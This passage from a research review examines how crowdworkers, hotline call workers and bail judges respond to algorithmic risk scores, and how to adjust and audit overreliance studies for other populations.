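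Green and Chen calculated the score's influence much like the weight of advice in the Airbnb experiment, but compared the average estimates of people who saw the score with those of people who didn't. The influence averaged 0.61, meaning estimates moved 61% of the way toward the score. Of all estimates, 41% matched the score exactly.

Participants deferred to the score a lot, but they had little reason to trust their own judgment. Answering 50% for every defendant guaranteed an average reward of 0.75 out of 1. People without the score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the score alone would have averaged 0.807. Participants saw only the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender, so they had almost nothing to help them notice the model's mistakes. Using the score instead of guessing unaided would have earned them only about 10 cents more.

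In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 1,156 workers to each estimate the risk that 40 defendants would miss court or be rearrested, for the same base pay and maximum bonus. Participants did not rely on the risk score more when it was more accurate, and in three of the five versions of the screen they relied on it less. Those who made their own estimate first did best, with an average of 0.782. But about 32% of the defendants in the sample had missed court or been rearrested, so a participant who answered 30% every time would have averaged 0.78.

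*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a much smaller effect in another experiment. Participants in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) changed their predictions in 7% of cases when they saw advice from an algorithm. This figure isn't comparable to an influence of 0.61, because it counts all cases and not just disagreements. If the advice contradicted a third of first predictions, for example, participants would have switched in about a fifth of disagreements.

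Judges also have to do more than predict what a defendant will do. They must weigh the risk of a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. Green and Chen (2021) therefore studied both predictions and decisions in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Some of their 2,140 crowdworkers estimated risks, while others decided whom to release or whose home improvement loan to approve. Those estimating risks earned $3 plus up to $1 for accuracy. Those making decisions earned a flat $3, since these decisions have no single right answer.

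Green and Chen kept the groups separate because asking people to estimate a risk would make them think about it more when deciding. The score changed people's decisions even after the researchers accounted for its effect on their estimates of risk. In the loan task, the score made people more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced lending by 8.3% in the researchers' simulations. Measuring only the accuracy of predictions would not have revealed this effect.

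### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

When someone calls the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county will investigate. Since August 2016, workers have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical tool computes from county records on the family. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

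The county later discovered that some of the software's database queries had returned zero when a family did have a record, so the tool worked with wrong inputs. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen. The fault created a natural experiment that researchers couldn't have run, because deliberately showing workers wrong scores would have been unethical.

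The researchers analyzed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the county was legally required to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label because of the fault. The 66% includes the wrongly labeled cases, so the gap in investigation rates between correctly and wrongly labeled cases was somewhat larger than 9 points.

Workers also seemed to compensate for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too high misled workers more often. Workers investigated overestimated cases less often than correctly scored cases only in the highest range.

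These results don't show that workers noticed the errors, because a worker who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern. Families with underestimated scores had more worrying records. But workers as a group responded to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, though they chose different ones. Among cases with a correct score in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

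Workers investigated these high-risk cases about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The displayed scores therefore don't easily explain why introducing the tool made a difference. Workers may have learned from other cases which parts of a family's record raised the score. Something similar seems to have happened in the second experiment by Green and Chen, where participants who saw the score after each first estimate made better first estimates than people who never saw it.

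The workers had several advantages over crowdworkers. They had heard the call, and they could look up hundreds of details in the county's data system, which still showed a family's correct history when the tool had wrongly counted zero. They had also done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

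The 57% is not an overreliance rate in the usual sense. Investigating a case that scored 18 when it should have scored 17 may still have been the right decision, and workers might have investigated many of these cases even if they had seen the correct score.

### A randomized trial with a bail judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomized trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

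A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court employees calculated the scores for every case. If the case number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the underlying criminal history. Prosecutors couldn't influence the case number. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area.

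*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Demanded cash when the recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Demanded cash when the recommendation was release | 15% | 11% |
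| Demanded cash in all cases | 25% | 26% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the score had little overall impact on the judge's decisions. The middle rows suggest that it made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others, and that these effects nearly canceled out. The same thing happened at the hotline, where the county investigated as many cases as its resources allowed. An average effect near zero is therefore poor evidence that people ignore an aid.

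The two groups may also have been more alike than they would be in separate courts, because the same judge saw the score in about half the cases and may have learned to predict it in the others. The researchers used only each person's first case to limit such effects.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Judging whether the score improved decisions is harder, because researchers need to know what each person would have done if released on a signature. They can observe this only for people the judge released that way. This selective labels problem makes simple comparisons misleading. A judge who releases only the ten safest people out of 100 will see few new crimes among them, but may have jailed dozens of others who would have committed none.

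Random assignment partly solves the problem. The table shows the trial's preliminary data on new crimes, as published by Imai and colleagues.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released on a signature, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Let N be the share of people who would commit no new crime if released on a signature. Nobody knows N, but chance decided who was in which group, so it should be about the same in both. The share of people who got cash bail unnecessarily is N minus the share released without a new crime. The score therefore changed unnecessary bail by

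(N − 53.1%) − (N − 52.4%) = −0.7 points.

N cancels out. The share of people who committed a new crime after release on a signature also fell, by 1.1 points, so with the score, the judge made slightly fewer mistakes of both kinds. The calculation assumes that the score affected people's behavior only through the judge's decision, which would be false if, for example, the judge told them about the score.

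With this many cases, the margin of error for the total change is about 7 percentage points either way, so the small improvement could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the people in the two groups and found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. The two papers report different rates of missed court dates (29% and 18%), but their figures for new crimes are closer. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic benefit, but the raw counts are compatible with a drop of 5 percentage points in the rate of mistakes, which would matter to a busy court.

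The judge had good reason to reject some of the recommendations. The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about a quarter. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. They couldn't calculate an exact figure, because when the judge demanded cash bail against a recommendation to release, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released as recommended.

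### Judges who override the advice

Other courts have introduced risk scores without running an experiment, so researchers have had to compare decisions before and after the change, or between judges. Kentucky required judges to use a risk score in all pretrial release decisions from 2011. According to Green and Chen, judges were advised to release 90% of defendants without money bail. The share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then gradually fell back.

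Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received an algorithm's recommendations to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges often overrode these recommendations. A defendant's age, job and marital status predicted more lenient sentences than the algorithm suggested, while being Black predicted longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following the advice consistently would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Some overrides therefore reflected a different view of how much risk to accept, while the racial pattern may reflect bias.

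Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that some judges improve on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them, while others do worse. Courts had assigned cases to the 62 judges at random, which made their records comparable. Both groups of judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The more successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved alleged violence against an adult or aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones tended to detain people with an address in another state, although an out-of-state address did little to predict misconduct.

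Judges in Kentucky and Virginia relied on the scores less over time. The radiologists in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues came to rely on the AI more, rejecting fewer of its positive results after the first year. One possible reason is that the two groups get different feedback. A radiologist may learn from later tests that the AI was right. A judge who follows advice to release someone hears about it if that person commits a crime, but a judge who detains someone never finds out whether release would have been safe. Judges may therefore come to think that recommendations to release people are worse than they are.

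The second experiment by Green and Chen gives this idea a little support. Participants who learned the outcome after each case matched the score on 43% of first estimates but 26% of later ones, and their accuracy fell to the level of people who never saw the score. But unlike judges, they learned about good outcomes as well as bad ones. Their estimates also shifted toward 0% and 100%, perhaps because each outcome was either yes or no.

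Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest overreliance. Whether the effects are modest depends on which studies one trusts. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which scores reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. That would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, which is not a small effect, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give more weight to the Wisconsin trial. They report that the judge followed 70% of recommendations when given the score, but the trial's own figures are 75.5% with the score and 70% without it.

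### Whether experiments exaggerate overreliance

Crowdworkers moved 61% of the way toward a risk score, while judges in Kentucky disregarded most of the advice to release people. The size of this gap depends on which figures one compares, so it is weak evidence that experiments exaggerate overreliance because participants have nothing to lose.

| People | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
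| Crowdworkers, Green and Chen | Movement of the average estimate toward the score | 61% of the distance |
| Participants, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Predictions changed after advice | 7% of cases |
| Bail judge, Ben-Michael and colleagues | Increase in agreement with the recommendation | 5.6 percentage points |
| Call workers, De-Arteaga and colleagues | Wrong "mandatory" labels followed | 57% of cases |

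The second and third rows are close, although one describes an experiment and the other a court. The judge would have disagreed with about 30% of the recommendations, so 5.6 points amounts to a net switch in just under a fifth of disagreements. The call workers' 57% is close to the 61% of wrong verdicts that crowdworkers followed in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. These comparisons show that the contrast between gullible crowdworkers and skeptical professionals comes partly from the choice of measure. They don't prove that people behave alike in both settings, because the figures in each pair don't measure quite the same thing.

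Any remaining difference could have several causes besides the stakes. One possible cause is that the crowdworkers had almost no information that the model lacked. Suppose a score puts a defendant's risk at 20%, but the police report shows that the defendant was arrested at the airport with a one-way ticket. A judge who reads the report has a good reason to reject the score. Higher stakes wouldn't give that reason to a crowdworker who sees only age, charge and criminal history.

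Judges also have more discretion than participants. A judge who fully believes a risk estimate of 40% may still release the person, because the law protects the liberty of people who haven't been convicted. Rejecting a recommendation in such a case doesn't show whether the judge trusts the score. Participants who earn money for accurate predictions have no such reason to depart from it. Training and months of experience with the same tool could also lead judges to use the score differently than participants do.

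Higher stakes don't always make people follow an aid less. Judges facing reelection followed more recommendations to detain people. Professionals can also respond to a score when nothing is at stake. Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in invented cases. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a richer one.

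Experiments may still help spot problems before a court adopts a score. In Green and Chen's first experiment, scores higher than people's own estimates had more influence when the defendant was Black (0.68) than when the defendant was white (0.54). Albright found a related disparity in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. But the Wisconsin trial found no substantial effect on racial differences, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the hotline's tool did not significantly widen them. The experiment identified a risk that courts should check for, but it couldn't predict where the problem would occur.

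A researcher could separate the effects of information and stakes by varying both. Half of the participants would see only the facts that the model uses, and half would also see the police report and the lawyers' statements. Within each half, some would earn a flat fee and others a large accuracy bonus. If the fuller file reduced overreliance at both levels of pay and the bonus had little effect, better information would be a more likely explanation than higher stakes for professionals' apparent skepticism. The researcher could also give the same files to a group of judges to see how much their training adds.

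The choice of cases would still be a problem, because researchers can pay participants for accuracy only if they know how the defendants behaved after release. Green and Chen therefore used only defendants whom judges had released, so their participants never saw those whom judges had considered too dangerous to let go. A score's mistakes may be different or easier to spot in such cases. Taking cases from the most lenient judges would help, since they release some people whom their colleagues would detain.

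## Adjusting a result to another population and auditing a published study

Most hospitals and courts will never run their own experiment on overreliance, so they have to estimate how their staff would use an aid from a study of other people. If the staff differ from the study's participants in a trait that the researchers measured, the hospital or court can correct for the difference.

### Reweighting a result

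Suppose researchers test a warning that an AI aid can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments with such warnings in a medical context, but the numbers in this example are invented. Frequent AI users follow 30% of wrong advice, and the warning lowers this by 2 percentage points. Everyone else follows 50%, and the warning lowers it by 12 percentage points. Frequent users make up 70% of the sample but only 20% of the staff at the clinic that wants to use the aid.

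| | Sample | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed without the warning | 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36% | 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46% |
| Reduction due to the warning | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 points | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10 points |

The published figures would understate both how often the clinic's staff follow wrong advice and how much the warning helps them. If the warning lowered overreliance by 5 points in both groups, only the estimate of how often staff follow wrong advice would need adjusting.

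A researcher with the original data can get the same result by weighting each participant by their group's share of the clinic's staff divided by its share of the sample. Frequent users get a weight of 20/70 ≈ 0.29, and the others get 80/30 ≈ 2.67. The adjusted result depends mostly on the less frequent users, who are a minority of the sample, so it is less precise. The usual formula for the effective number of participants is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. With 300 participants, the effective number is about 137, and the margin of error grows by roughly half.

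*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) describes two other methods. One is to model how each kind of participant responds and then predict the target group's responses. The other, doubly robust estimation, combines this model with the weights and works in large samples if either the model or the weights are correct. With only two groups, all three methods give the same answer. The choice of method matters when researchers adjust for several traits at once, such as age, education and AI use.

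All of these methods need a sample that includes both groups and a target population whose makeup is known, so the clinic would have to ask its staff the same question about AI use that the researchers asked. The methods also assume that frequent users at the clinic respond like frequent users in the sample, and likewise for the others. This is the hardest assumption to defend, because the clinic's staff may also be more skilled, more rushed or more worried about mistakes than the people in the sample.

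Evidence from outside research on AI advice suggests that adjusting a result to another population often fails. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used two projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same psychology experiments. They analyzed 680 studies at 65 sites and predicted each site's result from another's, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education and political views. The actual results fell outside the predicted ranges too often. They also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' measured traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

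After putting both on a common scale, Jin and colleagues found that the unexplained differences were often no larger than the measured ones. Researchers can use this pattern to decide how much to widen the predicted range. But the laboratories were trying to run the same study on similar people. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold when recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people, and a move from crowdworkers to doctors is at least as large a change.

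### Why no weighting turns crowdworkers into surgeons

If the target group consists entirely of surgeons and the sample has none, the weight for surgeons is 100% divided by zero. Three surgeons among 300 crowdworkers would hardly help, because the other 297 would get a weight of zero. The effective sample would be three people, and they would still be judging cases at home for a few pence.

Egami and Hartman divide external validity into four parts: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Weighting can correct for differences in population if the relevant trait varies within the sample. A condition that is the same for every participant, such as the absence of a patient, is part of the context, and the data contain no information about what would happen if it changed.

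Researchers can sometimes adjust for a feature of the context by varying it within the experiment. For example, if they vary the accuracy bonus, they can adjust for the money at stake, at least up to the largest bonus they offered.

### Testing how much an assumption matters

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the warning slows people down, so the clinic wants it only if it lowers overreliance by at least 4 points. The reweighted estimate is a 10-point reduction, so the decision stands unless the reduction is more than 6 points smaller at the clinic than among similar people in the sample. The clinic's managers won't know the true difference, but they may be able to judge whether one that large is plausible.

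When experiments have been run in several settings, the method of Boyarsky and colleagues gives a range of possible effects. In an example adapted from theirs, a warning lowers overreliance by 10 points in an experiment on crowdworkers, who have no training and nothing at stake, and by 4 points in an experiment on trained doctors treating real patients. A city wants to know how well the warning would work for newly hired benefits officers, who have no training but make decisions with serious consequences.

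Training and stakes together reduce the effect by 6 points, but the two experiments can't show how much comes from each. If their effects simply add up, the possible effect on the new officers depends on what else one assumes:

| Assumptions, added one at a time | Reduction in overreliance among new officers |
|---|---|
| None | Anything |
| Neither training nor stakes changes the effect by more than 8 points | 2 to 12 points |
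| Neither makes the warning more effective | 4 to 10 points |
| Neither changes the effect by more than 5 points | 5 to 9 points |

An even stricter limit of 2 points would contradict the data, because two changes of at most 2 points can't add up to 6.

Testing thousands more crowdworkers would make the estimate of 10 points more precise but wouldn't narrow these ranges much. A third experiment with untrained people and high stakes would answer the question directly. Boyarsky and colleagues had a harder problem when they tried to predict the effect of small loans in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. Those trials allowed only five independent comparisons, but their model had nine terms for differences between countries.

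### What a few experts add

A small replication with experts replaces some of these assumptions with data. As calculated earlier, a study in which 27 experts use both versions of a screen can estimate an effect to within about 10 points. Suppose the warning reduces the share of wrong advice they follow by 2 points. The estimate from crowdworkers is a 10-point reduction, which the researcher thinks could be off by 13 points in either direction for experts, including sampling error. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared margin of error gives an average reduction of 5 points, give or take 8. The experts' result gets almost two thirds of the weight, even though there were far more crowdworkers.

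When only the direction of an effect matters, Egami and Hartman suggest deliberately testing groups that differ. If the warning clearly helps crowdworkers, medical students and nurses, it should also help surgeons, as long as its effect on surgeons lies between the smallest and largest effects in those three groups. This assumption is weaker than assuming equal effects, but it fails for a design that helps novices and harms experts. At least one of the tested groups should therefore be close to the experts in skill.

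Few researchers do such an analysis. Egami and Hartman reviewed the experiments published in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019. More than 80% of the articles included some variation in people, treatments, outcomes or settings, but only 11% of the experimental studies had a formal analysis of external validity in the main text.

### What a report should contain

Readers can adjust a result only if the paper describes how the researchers got it. Kaur and colleagues offer a fill-in-the-blank paragraph for describing pay. It covers the purpose of the pay, the base amount and the reason for it, the bonus rule, the maximum bonus, and the average and median amounts participants received. For a study of overreliance, it makes sense to add the instructions, timing, recruitment and exclusions.

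| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose of pay | Whether it is meant to compensate people fairly, reward accuracy or imitate real stakes |
| Amounts | Base pay and the reason for it, maximum bonus, average and median pay per hour in each group |
| Payout rule | How answers turn into money, including thresholds and penalties |
| Wording | The exact text about pay, consequences and the aid's accuracy |
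| Time taken | Any deadline, plus the median and quartiles for each group |
| Recruitment | Where and when, which filters, how many people declined, which traits the researchers measured |
| Exclusions | Each rule, when it applied, how many people it removed from each group, and the result with everyone included |

Kaur and colleagues also recommend asking participants at the end whether the pay felt fair and whether the bonus motivated them. The trip-planning study mentioned earlier paid £8 an hour plus 20 pence per accurate answer, however complex the task. Participants did worse on the more complex tasks, perhaps because those tasks were harder or because people saw no reason to make more effort for the same money. Their answers about motivation could have helped distinguish these explanations.

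### Auditing a study of guilt judgments

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether a faulty AI misleads people less if they judge a case before seeing the AI's rating. They modeled the procedure on RisCanvi, which rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Prisoners there still undergo routine RisCanvi evaluations, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

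In the first experiment, 150 people on Prolific each read three invented criminal cases with seven witness statements. Within a case, the statements all pointed toward guilt or all toward innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right on the first two cases and wrong on the last. Participants could confirm its rating or change it to high, medium or low. They also gave their own judgment, half before seeing the rating and half afterward, when the rating was no longer on the screen.

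| Case with the wrong rating | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment right, AI not on screen | 66% | 37% |
| Decision right, AI on screen | 43% | 34% |
| Chose the AI's wrong rating | 14% | 20% |
| Chose "medium" with the AI on screen | 43% | 46% |

**Pay and pace.** The article does not state the base pay, whether there was a bonus, how long participants took or whether they had a deadline. Readers therefore can't estimate whether careful reading was worth the participants' time. The data are public and may include response times.

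**Stakes.** The article mentions no consequences for a wrong answer. The only hint that the task was serious was a line on the second screen saying that the answer would definitively close the case.

**Sample.** The researchers selected Spanish nationals whose first language was Spanish. Their average age was 33, and only 12 of the 150 reported work or study related to justice. The article reports no attention checks or exclusions. The researchers asked participants how confident they were in themselves and in the AI, but reported no measure of how often participants used AI, so a reader couldn't reweight the result by AI use.

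**Reasons for using lay people.** Agudo and colleagues acknowledge that prison and court officials would have been more realistic participants. They chose lay people, who were easier to recruit, and cited Green and Chen's 2021 paper for their belief that lay people and professionals behave alike. But all of Green and Chen's participants were crowdworkers, so their experiment couldn't have shown this. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) treated whether the two groups behave alike as an open question. They gave crowdworkers and a more targeted group a prediction task with a version of RisCanvi, and expected professionals to do better.

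**Measure.** Agudo and colleagues counted only people who chose the AI's wrong rating, 25 of 150 (17%), and concluded that participants did not comply excessively. But another 67 (45%) chose "medium", and some were probably compromising between the witnesses and the AI. Among participants who judged the case before seeing the AI's wrong rating, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43% after they saw it. The 17% therefore understates the AI's influence. Each participant also saw only one wrong rating, always on the last case, after two right ones.

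**Effect of the order.** The gap between 66% and 37% is too large to be chance, but it is between people who had not yet seen the wrong rating and people who had, so it shows that wrong advice changes people's judgments. The second row of the table tests whether judging first leads to better decisions. The gap there is 9 points and could plausibly be anything from −7 to 25.

A second, preregistered experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries supports this reading. It used nine cases with clearer witness statements, and the AI's rating was wrong in three of them. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had. With the rating on screen, 31% of those who had first judged without it and 30% of the others got all three of these cases right.

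**Comparison with RisCanvi.** Agudo and colleagues contrast the low compliance in their experiments with a newspaper report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. The 3.2% covers all ratings, while the 17% covers only wrong ones. If 90% of RisCanvi's ratings were right and officials never rejected a right one, a 3.2% disagreement rate would mean they rejected about a third of the wrong ones.

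The settings also differ in all four of Egami and Hartman's parts. Officials have professional experience, and they need a second person's approval to change a rating, so disagreeing takes more effort than clicking a button. They assess future behavior instead of past guilt, and their decisions affect actual prisoners. Weighting the 150 participants could not correct for all these differences. Agudo and colleagues state that they were not evaluating RisCanvi.

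The two experiments support, at most, a claim about the direction of an effect. When Spanish-speaking Prolific users see a wrong AI rating before judging an invented criminal case, their judgments move toward it. The experiments don't show that judging first improves the decisions people make while they can see the AI's rating, and they provide no estimate of how often prison officials accept wrong ratings.
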